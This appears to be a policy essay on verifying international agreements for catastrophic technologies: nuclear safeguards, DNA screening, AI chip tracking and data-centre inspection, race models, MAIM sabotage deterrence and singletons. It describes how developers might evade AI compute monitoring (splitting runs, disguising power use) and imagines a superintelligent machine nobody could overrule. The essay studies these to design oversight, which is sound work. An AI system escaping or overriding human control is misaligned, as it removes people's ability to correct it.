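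In January, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without reports and access it could not rule out that nuclear material had been diverted. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. In June, the head of the IAEA (2026) reported that all the agency's field verification in Iran had stopped in February.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. In November, 17 months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

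Safeguards therefore depend on the consent of the inspected state. Bombing declared sites may also make other governments less willing to declare theirs.

### A biological treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate and no routine way to check that its members comply.

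The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Outsiders suspected the truth, but nobody could demand an inspection, and no Russian president admitted that the military was responsible until 1992.

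Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Critics replied that even imperfect visits would make a programme as large as the Soviet one much harder to hide.

Tracking quantities of material works badly for anything that grows. A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium still has only 8 kg later, but a stolen drop of bacteria could grow a millionfold in twenty doublings, and the original container might look untouched. Equipment is weak evidence of weapons work because factories use the same tanks to make vaccines. Inspectors could look for signs such as a building with more security than its stated purpose requires, but these would more often justify further questions than establish a violation.

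The treaty could also do little about a lone attacker, even with inspectors. It requires governments to ban biological weapons within their own territory, but the police would have to find anyone who ignored the ban.

### Checking orders for DNA

Some of the monitoring that the treaty lacks happens at companies that make DNA. A laboratory that wants a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it, and a company that screens its orders does roughly the following:

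1. It compares the ordered sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
2. If they match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they might need the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a perfectly good reason.
3. The company fills the order, refuses it or contacts the authorities.

Monitoring orders need not cost much. If a company received a million orders a year and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, it would have 1,000 false alarms. If each took an hour, one employee could deal with them in about seven months.

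The system has several gaps. A customer refused by one company may find another that doesn't screen, and laboratories can buy machines to make DNA themselves. A list of known dangers can also miss new ones, particularly as AI tools get better at designing biological molecules that resemble nothing on the list. Bostrom sees similar weaknesses in rules on access to dangerous pathogens. Without global coordination, someone can look for a country with laxer rules, and the rules still focus on samples even though information and technology increasingly matter more.

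These gaps would matter less if every supplier screened orders and every DNA-making machine had the same check built in. But most screening today aims to stop people who lack a good explanation for their order, and a skilled scientist with a legitimate job, like the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, would often have one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents DNA screening as an example for AI companies, which could likewise detect and refuse dangerous requests. This can work when a model runs on the company's own computers, but not when someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

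### How an AI agreement might work

Several recent proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards and treat advanced AI chips like uranium. An agreement to limit the training of the most powerful models might involve four kinds of checks.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could register each new chip there, then track it to a data centre and through any resale until it is destroyed. According to the paper, this would be more effective than searching the world for hidden data centres.

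A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. A signal travels at most 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies to a trusted computer within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 km of it. This would be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing. The method fails if somebody can extract the chip's secret key and reply from elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that secure methods of this kind were at least two years away. Until then, inspectors would have to check the chips' locations in person.

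To allow data centres to be inspected, governments would declare where large groups of chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking buildings against their designs, as nuclear inspectors do, to rule out hidden rooms full of chips. Cameras could show whether anyone moved the chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment.

Monitors would need to tell whether a data centre is training a new model, which the agreement might forbid, or answering users' questions, which it might allow. Training and answering questions can draw power in different patterns, so a power meter might distinguish them without revealing any code or data. This method is promising but unproven against a developer who disguises one pattern as the other.

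A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks at every declared site. If inspectors could not be confident about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft compares this with American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a government inspector is present. Switching off a data centre would cost far more than delaying a day's slaughter, so companies would have a strong reason to help develop better checks.

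Under a reporting system, developers would declare each training run above a certain size, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the records of the chips. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but European officials do not monitor data centres abroad to check for unreported runs.

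A hidden project would have to get past all these checks and avoid being exposed by its own staff. If six independent checks each had a 50 per cent chance of catching it, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time. Real checks would not be fully independent, since a government that can fool inspectors at one stage may control the evidence at the next.

Nobody knows what such a system would cost. As a rough illustration, placing 20 inspectors at each of 500 data centres, at €150,000 per inspector, would cost €1.5 billion a year. That is almost nine times the budget for nuclear verification, but governments that wanted an agreement enough to admit inspectors could easily afford it.

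### Cheaper computing and small models

These methods work best while dangerous AI needs many chips. An Nvidia H100 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so a training run of 10^25 calculations would take about 3,000 of them a little over three months. The chips would use about 4 megawatts, enough for a few thousand homes. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding an operation of that size.

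But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. If it falls fourfold a year, as in the projection that Kembery quoted, and the whole saving goes into using fewer chips, the same result becomes much easier to hide:

| Years from now | Chips needed for the same three-month run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4 megawatts |
| 2 | about 190 | about 270 kilowatts |
| 5 | 3 | about 4 kilowatts |

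Three chips would use about as much power as two kettles. The projected improvement may be too fast, and some of the reduction in chips would come from better chips, which inspectors could still track. Even if efficiency only doubled every year, half the projected rate, the run would need fewer than 100 chips after five years.

An agreement could keep up by lowering the size at which its rules apply, but rules that once covered a few companies would then extend to universities, then small firms, and perhaps eventually people at home. Inspectors would also have to look for activity that resembles a great deal of harmless computing.

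A developer might also split one large run across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that this technique is increasingly successful, which makes hidden projects harder to find by inspection. Tracking each chip from the factory and protecting whistleblowers could still work, because the developer would need the same chips and staff wherever it put them.

Chip tracking would be incomplete from the start, because millions of chips are already in use and smugglers have moved some of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that tracking could also fail if other ways of making chips became practical, perhaps with the help of highly capable AI.

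Monitoring large training runs could delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but it could do little once people could download a model with that ability.

### The High-tech Panopticon

If one person with common materials could cause a catastrophe, there would be no plant or data centre to inspect, so states would need to intercept almost anyone who began preparing to cause one. Bostrom imagines a scheme for doing this, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

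"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical surveillance system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

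The system would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces and names unless an investigation needed them. AI and human supervisors would watch the officers too. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how such a system could be used.

Bostrom calculates that watching everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He gives that figure as an example of an affordable price, not an estimate of the current cost. For eight billion people, the total would be $1.1 trillion a year, more than 5,000 times the budget for nuclear verification. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself at that price by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

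Human review could easily exceed this budget. If the AI sent officers one ten-minute recording per person per week, reviewing them would take about 38 million full-time officers. At $30,000 each, their pay alone would use up the $1.1 trillion. With one recording per person per year, 740,000 officers would be enough. The cost therefore depends heavily on how often the AI raises false alarms.

### Eight million innocent suspects

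Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, as in Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual. Suppose also that a system checks all eight billion people, detects 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. No known method of predicting violence is nearly that accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 dangerous people | 7,920 | 80 |
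| Almost 8 billion others | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

The system is very accurate, but it still flags about 1,000 innocent people for every dangerous one. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Locking up everyone this system flags would imprison ten times as many innocent people per plotter.

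The system would also miss 80 people. If each could destroy one city, it would still have prevented most of the damage, but if any one of them could release a pathogen that killed billions, it would probably have failed. To miss fewer than one person on average, it would have to detect more than 99.99 per cent of such people.

A second test can reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first, independent of it, and used only on people already flagged, the number of innocent suspects falls from 8 million to 8,000. But the second test also clears some dangerous people, so the number missed rises from 80 to about 159. In practice, the two tests are unlikely to be independent. For example, both may flag someone who keeps unusual chemicals for a hobby.

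Investigating the first 8 million would be expensive but possible. Spending a month on each would take more than 700,000 investigators a year. The greater harm could be to the suspects, who might lose their jobs or their freedom because of a computer error. If the system wrongly flagged a fresh 0.1 per cent of innocent people every year, about one in twenty would come under suspicion at least once in fifty years.

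The same error rate would be almost harmless in a small group. Checking 191 states would produce a false alarm about once every five rounds, while checking the 180,000 genetics authors whom Sotos counted would produce 180 false alarms in each round. A government can also answer an accusation by letting inspectors look again, but a person can't easily prove that they have no plan to hurt anyone.

### Abuse, conformity and systems that never end

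Bostrom accepts that surveillance on this scale could do great harm, and he does not judge in his paper whether the benefits would outweigh that harm. A despot could use it to find opponents before they organised, which could make tyranny much harder to end. A majority could use it to punish unpopular beliefs or ways of living. Even under a decent government, people who knew that everything they said was recorded might become cautious and conventional.

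Surveillance at home also wouldn't stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at controlling their own people. The scheme would also need nearly every government to agree, because an attacker could prepare in any country that refused.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a real danger to appear before building such an intrusive system. The warning might be only hours or days, for instance if a blogger explained how to misuse a newly published discovery, while the system would take years to build. He suggests that states could build it in advance but leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on. He also quotes a warning that such a system, once established, "would be difficult to dismantle". The officials and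 companies that ran it would have jobs and contracts to protect, and they could cite the absence of attacks as proof that it worked.

His main answer is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. A court might have to approve a search, for example, while a separate privacy office held one of the keys needed to decrypt the result. This would protect people well against a single corrupt official, but much less against a government that had taken control of both the court and the privacy office.

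Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. That could be true, but a panicking government could also expand the careful system. A law could require the system to end on a fixed date unless parliament renewed it, though governments have often renewed emergency powers for decades.

### Watching materials instead of people

Monitoring can be far less intrusive when a weapon depends on something scarce. Inspectors who count plutonium don't need to know what anyone thinks, says or does at home. There are also fewer false alarms, because inspectors only need to check people who try to get the scarce item.

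For biology, Bostrom suggests tracking key materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, and requiring suppliers to know who their customers are. These measures would affect thousands of laboratories rather than billions of people. They would still intrude on scientists, and a background check can't reveal a motive that someone develops later.

Checks at a chokepoint can also protect secrets. A DNA company could use encryption to compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences without the company seeing the list or the organisation that keeps the list seeing the order. A power meter at a data centre could provide evidence about training without revealing a company's methods. In both cases the checker learns little beyond the answer to one question, which leaves less information for a future government to abuse.

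A chokepoint lasts only as long as people need the scarce item. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have remained hard to make for eighty years. DNA synthesis could become much harder to control if most laboratories owned a synthesizer, and chips will become a weaker chokepoint as models require fewer of them. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario has no chokepoint, because the ingredients are glass, metal and a battery.

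## Why is agreement harder among many actors?

Inspectors can enter only the countries that let them in, so most monitoring has to begin with an agreement. Agreement gets harder as the number of governments grows, because each gains less from its own restraint and there are more that might refuse to sign.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups tend to neglect their common interests because each member receives only a small share of what its own effort achieves. Suppose a safety measure costs a state $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected damage, spread equally over all states. If there are five states, the one that pays saves itself $2 billion, so it should adopt the measure even if nobody else does. If there are fifty, it saves itself only $200 million, so it will prefer to free ride, leaving the effort to others. Yet each state would be $9 billion better off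 if all fifty paid than if none did.

Group size does not always have this effect. If the measure saved each state $2 billion regardless of how many states there were, any of them would pay for it. A large group is also more likely to include a member with enough at stake to pay for everyone. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name, gives the example of a system to deflect asteroids, which one country could build for the whole world.

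But one country cannot exercise restraint on behalf of all the others. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify cases in which rational players make a catastrophe certain, although all of them would be better off avoiding it. Suppose each of 100 states can gain $3 billion from a risky technology, but each state that uses it adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost every state $200 billion. A state that uses the technology gains $3 billion and adds only $2 billion to its own expected losses, so it goes ahead. If all 100 do the same, the disaster is certain. If there were only two states, the risk would be 2 per cent.

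### When safety depends on the least careful member

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes two rules under which a group's protection can depend on one member's contribution rather than the sum of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much protection as its least careful member provides. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when one successful laboratory can supply a vaccine to everybody.

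Controlling access to dangerous materials, for example through DNA screening, is often a weakest-link problem, because a determined buyer can go to the one country that doesn't check. Eradicating polio is another, since the virus can return from any country that still has it. Anomaly notes that such problems give every country a reason to help the others, including failed states. Accidents are different, because each laboratory adds its own risk and better care in any of them helps.

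Hirshleifer showed that free riding causes a much milder shortfall under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, because a member that does less than the rest also lowers its own protection. Under the best-shot rule, the shortfall is worse than under the sum. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

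Good incentives do not help if a government is too poor to police its laboratories, or if its ruler wants the weapon. Willing governments may also give up because they doubt one another. Suppose that precautions use 1 unit of a state's resources and bring it a benefit worth 4 units if every other state takes them too, but nothing otherwise. The state should then take precautions only if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that all the others will. If each of the others independently has a 95 per cent chance of taking them, the chance that all do is 66 per cent with eight others and only 8 per cent with 49. Each of fifty states could therefore reasonably decide not to take precautions, even if all of them want the agreement to work.

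### Hold-outs, and how negotiators win them over

The same arithmetic applies to signing a treaty. If each state decides independently and has a 95 per cent chance of joining, there is a 63 per cent chance that all nine states in a small group will join, but only an 8 per cent chance that all fifty in a larger group will. For the larger group to have the same chance, each state would have to be about 99 per cent likely to join.

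Real governments take account of what others do, and those others can make it less attractive to stay out of a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is Barrett's main example of a treaty that did this well. Once enough countries had signed, members imposed trade sanctions on those that refused. Members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, set emissions limits for only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without limiting their own emissions.

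Trade sanctions against states outside an agreement create a tipping point. Suppose staying out saves a state $2 billion a year, and it loses $100 million a year for each member that refuses to trade with it. Once more than twenty states have joined, joining is cheaper than staying out. Negotiators therefore have to persuade about twenty states, after which the rest have a reason to follow.

Anomaly thinks this explanation of Montreal's success is incomplete, because the chemicals, unlike fossil fuels, had cheap substitutes. A government that believes it needs a nuclear weapon or the most advanced AI to survive also has no such substitute, so a threat to its trade may not be enough to make it agree.

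Negotiators can also begin with a small group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that some members of a large group may gain enough from a common good to provide it without the rest. If three states account for 90 per cent of a danger, an agreement among them removes most of it. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of joining, there is an 86 per cent chance that all three will. The other states benefit without contributing, which may seem unfair but does little harm unless one of them becomes dangerous itself.

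### Racing to be first

While they fail to agree, competitors may also make each other less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this with several teams that are racing to build the first very powerful AI:

- There are n teams. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
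- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have succeeded is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

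se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Each extra team raises that chance, because a team in a crowded race will probably lose if it plays safe, so it has less to lose by taking a risk.

Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the second team, and equals Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1). A leader that is only 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival will accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

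| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk more here than going from five to ten. With five teams, halving hostility (e) cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, and from 67 to about 45 per cent in the other two cases.

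More teams do not always make the race more dangerous. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

These percentages depend on an invented scale, so they are not forecasts for real companies. The model also has a single race with one winner, and teams in it can't become safer by borrowing a rival's methods. Its result on information is still worth taking seriously, because AI companies publish their test scores and know roughly how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and encouraging teams to merge, although a single AI project would have its own dangers.

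### Why inspection can feel like an attack

Knowing more about rivals may make a race worse, but no government will sign an agreement to stop racing unless it can check that the others are complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need for information is the main reason governments seldom limit their weapons. An inspector who can confirm that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns where the gates, guards and radars are. An agreement therefore has to let each government detect cheating without learning enough to help it attack.

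Their model has one state that might secretly build weapons and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state keeps to a deal if:

chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × value of the weapon − cost of the programme

Suppose a state that has signed a deal worth 10 units to it can run a secret programme that costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 50. The expected gain from cheating is 4. The state loses the deal if it is caught. A successful programme reveals itself, and spies have a 20 per cent chance of finding an unsuccessful one, so the chance of exposure is 28 per cent and the expected loss is 2.8. The state will cheat, because the expected gain is larger. If inspectors raised the chance of finding an unsuccessful programme to 40 per cent, the expected loss would rise to 4.6 and the state would keep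 its word. But if their visits also made the state's army easy to bomb, the state would be foolish to let them in.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its refusal left other governments suspicious and contributed to the invasion of 2003.
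- Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared that they would expose its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside.
- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. They accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where the visits would give little away.

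The trade-off probably gets worse as more members join, because each is another government that might misuse what it learns. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, a state that opens its sites to eight others faces a 34 per cent risk that at least one will misuse what it learns. With 49 others, the risk is 92 per cent. An international agency can reduce this risk by keeping its findings confidential, but only if its members trust the staff.

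AI data centres may be especially hard to open to inspection because the same computers can hold commercial secrets, military software and model weights worth stealing. That strengthens the case for narrow checks such as power meters.

Arms control is possible even when relations are tense, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks that looks beyond American and Russian treaties. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which depends more on what an inspection would reveal than on whether governments like each other.

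### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, is the largest attempt to stop a catastrophic capability from spreading. It took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

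About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If each had decided independently with a 95 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all of them would join would have been about 1 in 17,000. The treaty grew because its designers let it take effect once its three main sponsors and forty other states had ratified it. France and China stayed out until 1992. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty, and both had allies that relied on them for protection. Most other countries had no plans to build a bomb, so they gave up little in return for a promise that their neighbours would not build one either.

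Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a treaty with such wide membership can still fail to stop the few countries that most want the weapon. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later left. All four have nuclear weapons, and only five other countries do.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have not always withheld its benefits from countries that stayed out. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, although it had tested nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. They had reasons to want India as a partner, but the exception made membership look less valuable to countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade.

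North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member may leave with three months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that it had only that one day of notice left to serve. The other members have never agreed on whether this was valid, and the UN Security Council imposed no penalty that year. North Korea had built up a nuclear industry while it was a member, so it left with much of what it needed for a bomb.

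Only North Korea has withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in more than half a century. That is a good record, but even one withdrawal can do a lot of damage. South Korea and Japan now have a nuclear-armed North Korea as a neighbour, and both are debating whether to build nuclear weapons themselves.

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The most recent conference ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks. Like the conferences of 2015 and 2022, it produced no agreed outcome. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) reports that negotiators weakened much of the language about the nuclear states' obligations and still could not agree. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said it was "simply wrong" for nuclear states to neglect their own obligations while expecting other states to meet theirs.

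The treaty's conferences work by consensus, so a single objection can block an outcome. If each of 190 members independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, it would pass just 15 per cent of the time. The 2005 conference also failed, and a failed conference does not release anyone from the treaty. Three failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that the treaty is about to collapse. The nuclear states' plans to expand their arsenals are a better reason to worry, because they weaken the bargain on which the treaty rests.

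### Threatening sabotage instead

Deterrence can restrain rivals who will not sign an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might corrupt a training run with a covert cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre.

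In this argument, rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project because the state could either lose control of its AI and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate them. A sensible government would expect sabotage and not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep this situation stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

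Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A government that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows that one has happened, but a government that sabotages an AI project has to decide beforehand that the project is about to become dangerous. A reckless training run may look much like an ordinary one. Over many training runs, even a small chance of misjudging each one would add up to a serious risk of a mistaken attack.

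The effects of sabotage may also be temporary. Developers can restore a damaged model from a copy, and a government that expects attacks can spread its computers out or put them underground. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war the scheme is supposed to prevent. The request for openness also raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, since a rival that can see into a data centre learns how best to attack it.

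The scheme looks most workable with two or three rivals. Each state has to watch every other, so two states have two monitoring tasks between them, three have six, and nine have 72. With nine states, one that suffers sabotage may also not know which of its eight rivals to blame, which makes it harder to deter attacks on harmless projects.

With many rivals, states could sabotage dangerous projects too little and harmless ones too much. One successful attack on a dangerous project protects everyone, so each state will prefer that another take the risk of retaliation, which makes this a best-shot problem. Harmless projects are subject to the unilateralist's curse, since it takes only one rival wrongly deciding to attack.

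MAIM also does not work against a small group using a downloaded model, because the group has no data centre to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence is meant for states. They rely on different measures against terrorists, which are tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and having companies refuse dangerous requests.

### The Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November 2026. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree to four "guardrails", set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

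- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Burnham mainly worries that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

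So far the compact is a list of aims. The announcement contains no penalty for countries that stay out and no way to inspect a government's own AI projects. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could spare British companies from rules their competitors don't face, but Britain will be asking other countries for commitments it has not yet written into its own law.

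The United States is the largest obstacle to agreement. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The next day, G20 ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", in a statement published by the US Department of Commerce. They left room for international discussion, so a voluntary compact might be acceptable even though a new inspectorate would not be.

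China has its own project. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The United States did not sign. Two rival groups would make it easier for a country to choose the one with looser rules.

The US and Chinese governments have made some progress with each other. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Within days, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*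 (2026). In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that people must remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

An incident channel is a modest measure, but two governments can set one up without waiting for anybody else. It also reveals little, because each side decides what to report.

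The first accounts of the compact's prospects are cautious. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", which would avoid the need for all 21 G20 members to agree. If each member independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all 21 would agree only 34 per cent of the time.

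A smaller group would be easier to form, but it would be less useful if it left out the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, or China, whose developers publish the strongest open-weight models.

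## What can go wrong when only a few hold the power?

Concentration of power means that one or very few actors hold decisive capability and others cannot check them. A few actors may agree on restraint more easily than many. A single actor would have no rival to race or fight, but nobody could stop it.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls matters such as taxes and territory. It need not be a tyrant, or even a government:

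- A democratic world republic could be a singleton, with billions of people inside it pursuing their own goals.
- So could a world dictatorship.
- A superintelligent machine could be one if nobody could overrule it. It might do no more than enforce a few basic rules, and people might hardly notice it.
- Even a moral code could be one, if its followers favoured each other and punished breaches so reliably that it paid everyone else to join.

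All of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into nation states and international organisations. But empires have also broken up since 1945, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193.

### When nobody is left outside

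Bostrom's main worry about a bad singleton, a single power governing the whole world, is that it would have none of the outside pressure or help that a badly governed country usually gets from its neighbours. Neighbours may overtake such a country, invade it or take in people who flee, and their inventions may reach it anyway. Reformers can also point to them as proof that life could be better.

Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming ruinous in a given generation. If ten independent governments each rule a tenth of humanity, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one becomes ruinous, but only a one in ten billion chance that all of them do. If a single government rules everyone, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under a ruinous one. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases, but with ten governments there are almost always people living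 outside the ruinous ones who could help.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. That would help people find out which ways of living work best. But this variety would be weak protection against the singleton itself, which could end the arrangement whenever it became inconvenient.

### Governments that nobody could stop

The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere. He argues that the rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

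A ruler whom nobody can overthrow could still torture dissidents or ban free speech out of spite or fanaticism. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a career-advice non-profit, considers the hopeful argument that such a ruler would have no reason to do so, but does not find it very convincing.

The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. That is more than the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of a global catastrophe, but it happened in one small country. A world government that killed the same share of humanity would kill about two billion people. There would also be no other country to invade and remove it from power, as Vietnam did to the Khmer Rouge.

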